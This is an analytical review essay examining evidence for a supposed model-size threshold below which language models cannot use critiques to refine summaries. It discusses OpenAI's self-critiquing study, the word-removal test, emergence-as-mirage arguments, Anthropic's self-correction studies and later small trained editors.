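A topic-based summary answers a question about one aspect of a text. OpenAI's contractors read a passage (a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, usually news), wrote one to eight questions about it and answered each in about two to ten sentences. They usually included one question on a topic the passage did not cover, for which the correct response was no answer. In total, they wrote over 6,000 questions on more than 2,000 passages.

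In one example, a model was asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the refinement added "in the video game Minecraft" and changed little else. Most of the refinements that Saunders and colleagues print are of this kind. The task was easier in one way than the New York group's because it had no 48-token limit, so a model could add a detail without cutting another.

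The researchers finetuned each model on several tasks at once, so that the same model could answer a question, judge the answer, critique it and rewrite it. The table lists the main tasks and the number of training examples for topic-based summaries.

| Task | The model receives | The model produces | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question | An answer | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | A question and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have flaws? | 31,279 |
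| Critique | A question and an answer | A critique | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | A question, an answer and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Refinement | A question, an answer and, half of the time, a critique | A better answer | 14,323 |

The training set also included question-answering and general summarization tasks from earlier in the project, which added 19,194 refinements. The researchers removed the critique from half of all refinement examples to teach direct refinement. That leaves about 7,000 examples in which a model learned to revise a topic-based summary from a critique.

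People wrote all of those critiques. A labeler read several model-written answers, listed the flaws in each, roughly from most to least serious, and after each critique revised the latest version of the answer to fix that flaw. About half of the refinement examples therefore start from a model's answer, and the rest from one that a person had already partly rewritten.

The New York group had given its models only a prompt, so the smaller ones may have failed because they had not been shown how to use a critique. That explanation is much less likely for OpenAI's small models, which had been trained on thousands of worked examples. But in the test the models had to use critiques they had written themselves, and the training examples did not include any of those.

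### Scale as loss in nats per token

Saunders and colleagues used five pretrained models, which they describe as "unfortunately not directly comparable to one another" because of differences such as their pretraining text. To put the models on one scale, the researchers used each model's loss on finetuning examples held back from training.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has *T* tokens and the model gave probability *p*ₜ to the token at position *t*, the loss in nats per token is −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ. A loss of 1 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, and a loss of 0.9 corresponds to 41%. In this study, a model of "larger scale" is one with a lower loss.

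The researchers justify the choice by noting that parameter count correlates strongly with this loss among directly comparable models. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but readers can't convert the ranking into parameter counts, because the five models were not comparable. A model trained on more or better text can reach the same loss as a much bigger one.

Saunders and colleagues give no parameter count for any of the five models, in the main text or the appendices. They describe the models as being in the style of GPT-3 but do not match them to Ada, Babbage, Curie or Davinci. The best one may have been about the size of Davinci, but the paper doesn't confirm this, and the sizes of the other four are even harder to guess. The study can therefore show that refinement improved as loss fell, but not whether the improvement came at 7, 100 or 175 billion parameters.

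Loss has another drawback as a measure of scale here. The finetuning data included refinements, so a model that predicted labelers' refinements well would have a lower loss partly for that reason. The choice of measure therefore explains some of the finding that low-loss models refine better, but probably only a little, because refinements were one task among many.

Descriptions of the result tend to drop the distinction between loss and size. In their own list of contributions, Saunders and colleagues write that the improvement "scales favorably with model size, with small models showing no improvement". In OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the researchers write that large models improve their outputs using self-critiques, "which small models are unable to do". Paul Christiano, who used to work with the team, also calls the horizontal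 axis of the refinement plot "model size" in his Alignment Forum post about the study, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. Someone who had read only these accounts would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had compared parameter counts.

### How a model refined its own answer

For conditional refinement, a model answered a question, critiqued its own answer and then rewrote it. The researchers sampled all the texts at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and at 1 it draws tokens at the model's own probabilities.

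The same model also scored the texts it wrote. To get the critiqueability score, the researchers asked the model whether an answer had flaws, then divided the probability it gave to "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.2, the score was 0.6. A low score means the model predicts that people would find nothing wrong. The helpfulness score works the same way for critiques, except that a high score is good.

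With these scores, the researchers could have a model write several texts and keep the best one by its own reckoning. They compared the following methods:

| Method | What the model wrote after its first answer | How it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 answers | New answers from scratch | Lowest critiqueability score |
| Direct refinement | One rewrite | No choice among rewrites |
| Best-of-8 direct refinement | Eight rewrites of the first answer | Lowest critiqueability score |
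| Conditional refinement | One critique, one rewrite | No choice among critiques |
| Conditional refinement, best-of-8 critique | Eight critiques, one rewrite | Highest helpfulness score |

Some first answers had no flaws, and rewriting those could only make them worse. In the main comparison, the researchers therefore let the model keep its first answer, based on the critiqueability scores of the original and the refinement. They also ran a "forced" version without this option. Labelers then compared each result with the same model's first answer, so 50% again means no difference.

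The option to keep the original can raise the win rate even if the model revises poorly. Suppose that a refinement is better than the original half of the time and that the model can always tell which is better. It then keeps the original in half of the cases, which count as ties, and submits a winning refinement in the other half. The win rate is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1), or 75%. Saunders and colleagues give the general ceiling for choosing the best of *N* samples as 1 − 1/(2*N*), which is 75% for two samples and about 94% for eight. A win rate above 50% can therefore reflect skill at choosing between texts instead of skill at revising them. A model that revises badly can also stay near 50% by keeping its first answers.

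### The win rates

Both kinds of refinement "significantly" outperformed the original answers for the larger models and had "little to no effect" for the smaller ones. Saunders and colleagues publish the win rates only as plots and do not name the smallest model with a win rate above 50%. They call the results "somewhat noisy".

Christiano gives a rough win rate of 60% for the upper end. He finds this suggestive but too small to be "decisive evidence of critique quality rather than some other weird thing going on". In April, InstructGPT's single refinements from human critiques had won about as often, but on a different task and with different judges.

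In the forced version, where models could not keep their first answers, small models were "exceptionally bad" at conditional refinement. Their results near 50% in the main comparison therefore don't mean that their rewrites were as good as their first answers. More likely, the scoring step discarded many of the bad rewrites. The forced version is better evidence of a scale effect because it had no selection step that could hide a bad rewrite or improve the result.

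The evidence that the critique itself helped is weaker, even for the larger models. Refinement using a critique appeared to beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Refinements improved when the model had more critiques to choose from, though this result was also noisy. Christiano thought that refinement using a single critique was "maybe" slightly better than direct refinement.

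Choosing among eight critiques takes more computation than writing one direct refinement, which gives the critiques an advantage in that comparison. When the model instead wrote eight direct refinements and kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score, the result was competitive with conditional refinement and possibly better. The two methods involve similar amounts of writing, since one produces eight short critiques and one rewrite, and the other produces eight rewrites. Saunders and colleagues conclude that critiques "may not be competitive if controlling for compute", meaning when the methods use equal computation. In the announcement, the researchers omit this caveat and write that better critiques lead to better improvements than worse critiques or none.

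In the New York group's April experiment, by contrast, a human critique had added about ten points over direct refinement. A likely reason is the source of the critiques. A person who has read the post can point out something the model missed. A model that critiques its own answer has only the passage and its own abilities, and it can use both without first writing a critique.

The ten refinement examples in the appendix, all from the largest model, fit this explanation. Each shows one refinement from a randomly chosen critique, one from the best of eight critiques and one direct refinement. In nine of the ten, the direct refinement fixes a fault that at least one of the two critiques had named. For a cricket tournament in Sharjah, the chosen critique was that the answer should mention the winners, and the conditional refinement added that Sri Lanka had won. The direct refinement is identical.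 The examples overstate the overlap, because the researchers printed only cases in which a labeler had ranked all three refinements above the original. But they show how often the model could find the fault without a written critique.

The ten examples also suggest that length played a part. In nearly all of them, the refinement keeps all or most of the first answer and adds a sentence or clause. Christiano thought the trade-off between length and detail was unclear in the cricket example. Stiennon and colleagues had found that longer summaries tend to win comparisons, and Saunders and colleagues do not report a correction for length. If larger models were also better at finding true details to add, some of the scale effect would come from longer answers.

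### Writing a critique and using one

The main problem with using the study as evidence for a threshold is that each model did every step itself. To improve an answer by conditional refinement, a model had to write a useful critique, recognise the best of several, act on it and judge whether the rewrite was better than the original. Failure at any step could keep the win rate at 50%, but the threshold claim concerns only the ability to act on a critique.

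Saunders and colleagues also found that critiques improved with scale. Labelers rated larger models' critiques of their own answers as helpful more often, even though those answers had fewer flaws to find. Even the best model's critiques were substantially less helpful than those people wrote. The same model produced better refinements when it chose from more critiques, so the quality of a critique clearly affected the result. A small model may therefore have failed because it was working from a bad critique. If a critique describes a flaw that isn't there, a model that follows instructions well will damage the answer by trying to fix it.

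Saunders and colleagues do not report a test in which all five models revised the same answers using the same critiques. Such a test would have separated how well each model revised from how well it wrote critiques. The researchers could have run one, because their test set contained 1,823 refinement tasks for topic-based summaries and labelers wrote critiques whenever they collected refinements. The New York group made a similar comparison in its word-removal test, giving all eight models identical critiques.

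More than four years later, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, used one model to write a first answer, a second to critique it and a third to rewrite the answer, so they could vary each step separately. They tested newer models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, on five benchmarks. In one series of tests, they changed the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters.

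The rewriting model's size mattered a great deal and the critic's size hardly at all, though even a small critic was better than none. A rewriting model that was too small could make the answer worse. The pattern was much the same for Gemma 3, which ranges from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The damage done by small rewriting models resembles the forced result from 2022. If the OpenAI models behaved the same way, the small ones failed mostly because they rewrote badly, and better critiques would not have helped them much. That would support the view that the ability to use a critique depends on scale. But the comparison is loose. A small critic in 2026 may write better critiques than a large one did in 2022. If so, Yang and colleagues never tested critiques as poor as those from OpenAI's smallest models. Also, a rewriting model that does equally well with weak and strong critics may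 be using the critique only as a cue to look at the answer again.

### Different starting points and uneven training data

The baseline also changed with scale, because labelers compared each refinement with the same model's first answer. Labelers judged fewer than 15% of the worst models' first answers flawless, compared with more than 30% for the best models. A refinement can at best tie with a flawless answer. If a model kept every flawless answer and improved all the others, its win rate, counting a tie as half a win, would be 85% with 30% flawless answers and 92.5% with 15%.

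The small models thus had more room to improve and still did not, which makes the direction of the scale effect more convincing. But the shape of the curve is hard to interpret because the models started from summaries of different quality. A 60% win rate over a good first answer is not directly comparable to a 50% win rate over a poor one. A better test of where the ability begins would start every model from the same summaries, as InstructGPT's refinements did in the New York experiment.

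The training data may have put the small models at a disadvantage. Labelers usually critiqued and rewrote answers from the best model available at the time, so the data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs. A small model learned to correct a better model's mistakes, but in the test it had to correct its own, which were probably more frequent and of different kinds. Saunders and colleagues mention this imbalance when discussing their results on critique quality and believe its effect was minimal, but they do not report a test of it, such as finetuning a small model on critiques of its own answers.

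They are cautious about whether the trend holds in general. On four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers or alphabetizing words, the link between scale and the quality of self-critiques was less consistent. They write that they have "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend", but in the same paragraph they say they believe models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". They give no size for this threshold, which concerns writing critiques.

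### Error bars and labelers

Saunders and colleagues do not state how many comparisons lie behind each point in the refinement plots. OpenAI released the training data and the results of the experiment on helping labelers, but the paper's description of these files mentions no refinement comparisons by model. The test set had 770 topic-based questions. If labelers made one comparison for each, a win rate of 60% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. With 200 comparisons it would be 3.5 points. A five-point gap between two methods would be about two standard errors of the difference with 770 comparisons, but only about one with 200. It is therefore unclear whether the gaps that determine the order of the methods for the larger models are reliable.

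The error bars on the plots show one standard error on each side. If two points have bars of equal length that just touch, the gap between them is 1.4 times its standard error, assuming independent samples. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six if there were no real difference.

More comparisons would not correct for flaws that labelers overlook. In the experiment on assistance, labelers without help found something to criticise in 54% of the model's answers, compared with 78% for labelers who saw model-written critiques. When people deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, unaided labelers found it only 27% of the time. Those labelers worked on longer passages than most in the training data, so labelers may have missed less in the refinement comparisons. But they could still easily have preferred a refinement that added a false detail to an original that only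 left something out.

One of the ten printed examples probably shows this. The question asks for the opposing views in an article about protests in Washington and the actions of its mayor, Muriel Bowser. In its first answer, the model wrote that the local chapter of a Black Lives Matter organisation had accused the mayor of appeasing white liberals and ignoring the activists' demands. The best of eight critiques was that the answer did not mention President Trump's views, which was a fair point. The refinement added them, but it also attributed the activists' complaint to Trump. The labeler still ranked the refinement above the original, either because they missed the mistake or because they thought the added material outweighed it.

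Such errors may not affect all five models equally. Larger models' answers were harder to criticise, partly because they were better and perhaps partly because their mistakes were less obvious. If labelers missed more of the mistakes that larger models introduced while refining, the plots exaggerate how much those models improved. Saunders and colleagues consider systematic oversights like these a more serious weakness in their measurements than random ones. They report that labelers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons, close to the rate in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

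## 2023: whether the jump lay in the models or in the measure

By the end of 2022, two groups had reported that only larger models benefited from critiques. The New York group had compared parameter counts on the word-removal test, and OpenAI had compared training losses on summaries. Neither put the limit at 100 billion parameters. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the answers, and their argument fits the word-removal test closely. Other experiments of the period found that self-correction began at 22 billion parameters, or that critiques helped small models most.

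### From 175 billion to 100 billion

In their 2022 abstract, Scheurer and colleagues in New York reported that "only large language models (175B parameters)" used feedback accurately. In their 2023 abstract, they wrote that "large language models accurately incorporate feedback" without defining "large", and gave the figure in the introduction instead.

Searches of the research literature found no paper that credits either the New York or the OpenAI study with a threshold of 100 billion parameters, though they did not cover every paper that cites the two. The closest match is in *RL4F* (2023), a paper on training a model to write critiques. It says that OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) both found direct refinement to be the stronger method, "especially when the model size is large >50B".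 OpenAI's study gives no parameter counts, so the figure can't come from there, but it may come from the 52-billion-parameter model in the Anthropic paper. The claim also concerns the size above which a model does better without a written critique, not the size it needs to benefit from one.

Other papers repeated the idea without giving a specific size. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023), Yu, Peng and colleagues wrote that earlier work had shown self-improvement to be "absent and difficult to learn for smaller models". They trained LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, to improve its own answers, and its results on mathematics and reasoning tasks improved by up to 7.13%.

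Chain-of-thought prompting is a different technique, in which the worked examples in a prompt include intermediate reasoning steps and the model writes out similar steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the technique "only yields performance gains when used with models of ∼100B parameters". Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

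Later writers have overgeneralized that finding. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) cites the paper for the view that "few-shot" abilities in general require more than about 100 billion parameters, although its footnote quotes the narrower sentence about chains of thought. Writers may have applied the figure to critiques in a similar way. This is a guess, since no paper found so far links the two findings, but both date from 2022, involve the GPT-3 family, and concern text that a model must use before it answers.

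### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. The claim about critiques has this form. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered another explanation for many such reports.

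*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* starts from the observation that a model's loss per token tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, it assumes that a model with *N* parameters has a loss of (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. The model then gives the correct token a probability of *p* = e^(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), which rises gradually towards 1 as *N* grows. If an answer counts only when all *n* of its tokens are right, and the tokens are independent, the score is about *p*^*n*.

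Raising *p* to a power bends the curve sharply. With 15 tokens, a model that gets 70% of tokens right scores 0.5%, one that gets 80% right scores 3.5%, and one that gets 90% right scores 21%. Per-token accuracy rises by ten points each time, but on a graph the first two models seem to have no ability and the third seems to have acquired it suddenly. The illusion can be stronger if the test set is so small that a low score is recorded as zero, or if there are so few large models that the graph has a gap where it rises.

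Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 sizes that the New York group had used. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they added test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

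They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option gets the highest probability. Near misses earn no credit under either measure. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose with small image-recognition networks. The networks improved steadily at reading handwritten digits, but appeared to leap when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

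They leave open the possibility that some jumps are real. They mention another hypothesis, that models learn skills in separate chunks and that a task becomes possible once a model has every chunk it needs. Deleting a word on request might be such a task, since it combines finding the word, copying the rest and repairing the grammar.

### The word-removal scores, step by step

The word-removal test has most of the features that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about. It gave credit only for an exact match, the answers were often long, and it included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Only the size of the test set, about 1,350 prompts, was adequate.

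If a correct answer takes 15 steps and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, that probability is the 15th root of the score. The number of steps and their independence are both assumptions, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is untrue even in their own examples. The third column of the table gives the results for the plain GPT-3 models in 2022. The last column rests on a different assumption, explained below.

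| Model | Exact-match score | Success per step, 15 equal steps | Success per deletion, perfect copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.0% | 74% | 3% |
| Babbage | 1.1% | 74% | 3% |
| Curie | 8.7% | 85% | 19% |
| Davinci | 38.5% | 94% | 58% |

With 15 equal steps, the jump disappears. Curie has about five times as many parameters as Babbage and is 11 points better, while Davinci has about 26 times as many parameters as Curie and is nine points better.

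Answers in the real test varied in length. If "such a nice person." takes five tokens and each insult that had to stay adds four (a comma, "and", an article and the insult), the targets ran from 5 to 41 tokens. Treating each token as a step gives about 60% for Ada, 61% for Babbage, 83% for Curie and 95% for Davinci. The range is wider, but the gain from Babbage to Curie is still larger than that from Curie to Davinci.

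The number of steps does not affect the shape of the trend in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula either, because −ln(score) = *n*(*N*/*c*)^*α* and a different *n* only rescales the curve. A curve of this form through Babbage's and Davinci's scores predicts about 7% for Curie, which scored 8.7 ± 0.8%. Curie therefore did slightly better than steady improvement would predict, and there is no sign of a sudden jump at larger sizes. The test is weak because fitting the curve's two adjustable numbers leaves only two models to check it against. The curve also fits Ada badly, predicting 0.1% when Ada scored 1.0%.

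A smooth trend would still not show that Curie could use a critique, because most of the steps in an answer are copying and only a few depend on which insults the critique named. Suppose instead that every model copied perfectly and deleted each named insult with probability *s*. Of the 27 combinations of sentence length and removal count, ten name one insult, nine name two and eight name three, so the score is (10*s* + 9*s*² + 8*s*³)/27. Solving this for *s* gives the last column of the table. On this assumption, Davinci deletes a named insult about three times as often as Curie.

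Both assumptions reproduce the published scores exactly, so the scores are not enough to choose between them. The truth probably lies in between. A Curie with an 85% chance of success at each step could have nearly managed the task, while one with a 19% chance of making each deletion would have mostly ignored the critique.

Rescoring the answers by token edit distance would not show whether the jump came from the models or the measure. If a sentence had ten insults and the task was to remove one, a model that repeated the sentence unchanged would be only about four tokens out of 41 away from the target, and would look nearly perfect. A better measure would count how many of the insults named in the critique a model deleted and, separately, how many of the others it kept. A researcher could also compare the probability a model gives to the correct sentence with and without the critique in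 the prompt.

### Where the threshold falls

Even if the scores are taken at face value, the model size at which the ability "appears" depends on the pass mark. The table estimates the size, between Curie's and Davinci's, at which a model would reach each pass mark. One column assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the other uses a curve of the form Schaeffer and colleagues used, passing through the two models' scores.

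| Pass mark | Size on a straight line | Size on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13 billion | 16 billion |
| 20% | 23 billion | 29 billion |
| 30% | 69 billion | 78 billion |
| 35% | 119 billion | 126 billion |
| 40% | No model passed | No model passed |

None of these sizes was measured, because no model in that range was tested. Raising the pass mark from 20% to 30% triples the threshold on the straight line. A threshold of 100 billion would require a pass mark of about 33%, and nothing in the experiment gives a reason to choose that score. The New York group's standard, a "non-negligible" share of correct answers, is closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. A pass mark below 11% would make no sense, since a program that always wrote "such a nice person." would pass.

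### When the whole answer has to be right

The main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often need the whole answer to be right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that better measures help with prediction, but objects that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin". Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which does little to help them predict the next one.

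This reply is somewhat persuasive for the word-removal test, because someone who wants an insult removed has no use for a sentence that still contains it. But the test was stricter than such a person would be, since it also counted a stray comma as a failure.

The reply is weaker for summaries, which the popular claim is about. A revised summary that addresses only two of a critic's four points may still be better than the original. The New York group itself counted addressing one point as enough.

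The number of attempts also matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that models often produce at least one correct answer to a hard problem when given many attempts. Each model had one attempt per prompt in the word-removal test, but InstructGPT wrote 20 refinements per critique in the summarization experiment. If Curie had an 8.7% chance on every prompt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would be right 84% of the time. More likely, it could solve a few easy prompts and almost none of the others, so extra attempts would add much less.

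The argument about exact match does not apply directly to OpenAI's result, because labelers there chose the better of two answers. Human judgement could also have a threshold, if people miss small improvements but reward slightly larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured this. But labelers who miss small differences should produce ties or random choices, which would not explain why the small models' rewrites were "exceptionally bad" when Saunders and colleagues did not let the models keep their first answers. OpenAI's evidence for an effect of scale is therefore stronger on this point than the word-removal scores.

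Later work has found jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice questions, to test copies of models saved during training. It reports accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three improved abruptly once training loss fell below a certain value.

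If that result extends to critiques, the threshold would be a level of loss, which is how Saunders and colleagues measured scale. A fixed parameter count would then be a poor guide to whether a model had reached it. But the result concerns multiple-choice questions, and choosing among four options is very different from rewriting a paragraph.

Two recent surveys take a middle position. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but points to sharp changes that researchers have seen in continuous measures and inside models during a single training run.

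*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers replace exact match with a continuous score where they can, break the results down by difficulty and vary the prompts. Neither New York paper reports any of these checks for the word-removal test.

### Self-correction at other sizes

Two Anthropic studies from the same months tested related abilities across a range of model sizes. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without a critique. They gave a model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then either criticised its reply according to one of 16 written principles before rewriting it, or rewrote it directly.

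They scored the results with a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons of harmlessness. For the smaller models, revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher than direct revisions. For the larger models the two scored about the same, although critiqued revisions were "always slightly better". This contradicts the account in *RL4F* that the largest model did better without a critique.

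This result is also nearly the opposite of a minimum size for using critiques, since the critique made the most difference to the small models. One possible reason is that the larger models could already identify what was wrong with a harmful reply. Bai and colleagues read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. They also warn that their preference model's scores become less reliable at the high end, which could hide differences between good revisions.

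The task differs from summarization in ways that probably help small models. The critique request specified what to look for, and the prompt included examples of critiques and revisions. A model can make a reply harmless by declining to help, whereas improving a summary usually requires finding a missing detail in the post and stating it correctly. The judge, also a model, scored only harmlessness, so a dull or unhelpful revision could still do well.

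*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) shows that drawback in a later test of the same method on Llama 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Harmlessness improved by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9%, and the model showed signs of collapse, which is degradation caused by a model training on its own flawed outputs. The paper suggests having a stronger model check the revisions before the small one trains on them.

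*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), the second Anthropic study, is the source of the 22-billion figure. It tested eight models, with 0.81, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. Three of these sizes fall in the range that the New York group did not test. All eight models were trained with human feedback to act as helpful assistants.

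The researchers asked each model a question that invited a stereotype, then asked it again with an added instruction to avoid bias. In a third version, the model first described how it might avoid bias and then answered. "Self-correction" here means responding to an instruction, since no model received a critique of an earlier answer or rewrote one.

They used three tests, and the results varied between them:

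- In a set of multiple-choice questions, one asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without giving enough information to tell. The bias score stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters and then rose abruptly. At 175 billion, the instruction reduced it by about 43%, and writing out the reasoning first reduced it by about 84%.
- In a test of pronouns, the models filled in "his", "her" or "their" in sentences about people's jobs. The instruction weakened the link between their choices and the real share of women in each job, but only in models of 22 billion parameters or more.
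- In a test of law school admissions, the models decided whether a professor should admit a student, with only the student's race changed. The instruction made little difference below 52 billion parameters. At that size, the model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students without the instruction and about 5% more likely with it.

The multiple-choice result is poor evidence that small models could not correct themselves, because their answers showed almost no bias to correct. The pronoun test is more informative because, before the researchers added the instruction, pronoun choices correlated with real employment figures about equally strongly at every model size. The smaller models therefore had something to change, but did not change it when instructed.

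Even within one study, the apparent threshold moved from 22 to 52 billion parameters when the task changed. The results also depended on training. The multiple-choice effect was strongest in the 175-billion-parameter model after the most training on human feedback. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the 22-billion threshold.

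## Late 2022 to 2026: smaller models that revise summaries from critiques

The claim that small models can't use critiques can mean that they fail when given a critique in a prompt without training, that they fail even after training on examples of refinement, or that they do it less well than large models. The New York group's word-removal test used prompts alone, and OpenAI's trained models worked from their own critiques. Other researchers have given better critiques of summaries to models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. After training, even the 3-billion-parameter models followed these critiques well. Prompting alone worked for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 but not for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Larger models usually do better, with some substantial exceptions.

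### Trained editors with 3 billion parameters

The earliest clear counterexample dates from December 2022, and the New York group cites it in its 2023 paper. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) collected written corrections of one-sentence news summaries from an existing summarization model, Pegasus, and trained models to apply them. Paid annotators checked 2,561 of the summaries and found factual errors in 71%. For each faulty summary, an annotator explained the error, wrote an instruction for correcting it and then edited the summary.

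In one example, the summary named the television series *Planet Earth II*, which the article did not mention, and the annotator said to remove the information about the series. This resembles the word-removal test, except that the sentence is a real summary. The two most common kinds of instruction were to remove information and to replace it.

Liu and colleagues trained three editors on the 701 faulty summaries in their training set. T5-3B and T0-3B have about 3 billion parameters each, and T0pp has about 11 billion. They trained versions with and without the instructions, and those without are the no-critique baseline. In the table, similarity is the word overlap (ROUGE) with the annotator's edited summary, and 100 is a perfect match. DAE is an automatic measure of factual consistency.

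| Editor | Similarity, no instruction | Similarity, with instruction | DAE, no instruction | DAE, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 76.0 | 86.4 | 0.784 | 0.876 |
| T0-3B | 76.1 | 88.4 | 0.821 | 0.894 |
| T0pp (11B) | 77.0 | 88.7 | 0.835 | 0.904 |

The unedited summaries scored 76.0 for similarity and 0.704 on DAE, so editing without instructions improved factual consistency but brought the summaries hardly any closer to what the annotators wanted. Instructions added 10 to 12 points of similarity and 0.07 to 0.09 on DAE, and they helped the 11-billion-parameter editor no more than the two smaller ones.

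The same annotator wrote both the instruction and the edited summary, so similarity to that summary mostly measures how closely an editor followed the instruction, not whether the summary improved. Annotators judged 100 of T0pp's edits and found that 97% were more factually consistent than the originals and 91% followed the instruction. They did not judge edits by the smaller editors or edits made without instructions.

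The benefit shrank when a model wrote the instructions. With instructions from a second trained T0pp model, the editor's DAE score rose from 0.835 to 0.859, about a third of the gain from the annotators' instructions. OpenAI's models had likewise gained little from their own critiques.

A few months earlier, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) had trained editing models of the same two sizes for *PEER*. They used about five million Wikipedia edits, along with the human editors' comments on what they changed. The model treats each comment as a plan to carry out, such as adding more information. On unseen Wikipedia edits, the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced the human editor's text exactly 23.1% of the time when it had the plan, compared with 18.0% for a version trained and tested without plans. On Wikinews articles, whose edit history the model had not trained on, the plan raised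 the overlap with the human editor's changes from 10.8% to 21.3%.

These plans are instructions, not critiques, and none of the tests involved revising a summary. The results still bear on the threshold because Schick and colleagues also tested text-davinci-001, the 175-billion-parameter model that the New York group used to refine summaries. They ran six editing tasks with one fixed instruction per task and used SARI to score the words each model added, deleted and kept. The best 3-billion-parameter version of PEER averaged 43.6, compared with 39.4 for text-davinci-001. PEER's lead came entirely from three tasks that use Wikipedia text, which resembles its training data. The larger model did better at correcting grammar, simplifying sentences and improving fluency.

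The comparison also included T0pp, which Schick and colleagues call T0++. They only prompted it, and it averaged 24.1, worse than the 28.9 for returning every text unchanged. Yet after Liu and colleagues trained the same model on about 700 examples, it followed 91% of its instructions. The tasks differ, so comparing the results doesn't measure the effect of training precisely, but they suggest that a model that fails when prompted may only need training. Size without such training didn't help much either. The plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 31.5.

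It is therefore false that small models cannot learn to use critiques of summaries, at least when the critique is a specific correction.

### Prompting models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, compared prompted and trained models at correcting factual errors in summaries. First, a checking model, MiniCheck, looked for sentences that the source did not support. For each such sentence, a critic model identified the faulty words, explained the error and suggested a fix. A refiner then rewrote the summary, with instructions to change as little as possible.

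Wadhwa and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4 to revise summaries using critiques. They also trained versions of the Llama models on corrections that GPT-4 had written for roughly 1,250 faulty summaries. The Llama models received critiques from a critic trained from the same Llama version, and GPT-4 wrote its own critiques.

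The table shows the results on 267 short summaries of interviews, more than half of which were already correct. GPT-4 also acted as judge, rating factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Refiner | Trained to refine | Change in rating | Summaries improved | Summaries made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | −0.27 | 8% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | +0.15 | 13% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | +0.39 | 16% | 2% |
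| Llama 3 8B | Yes | +0.33 | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | No | +0.53 | 21% | 2% |

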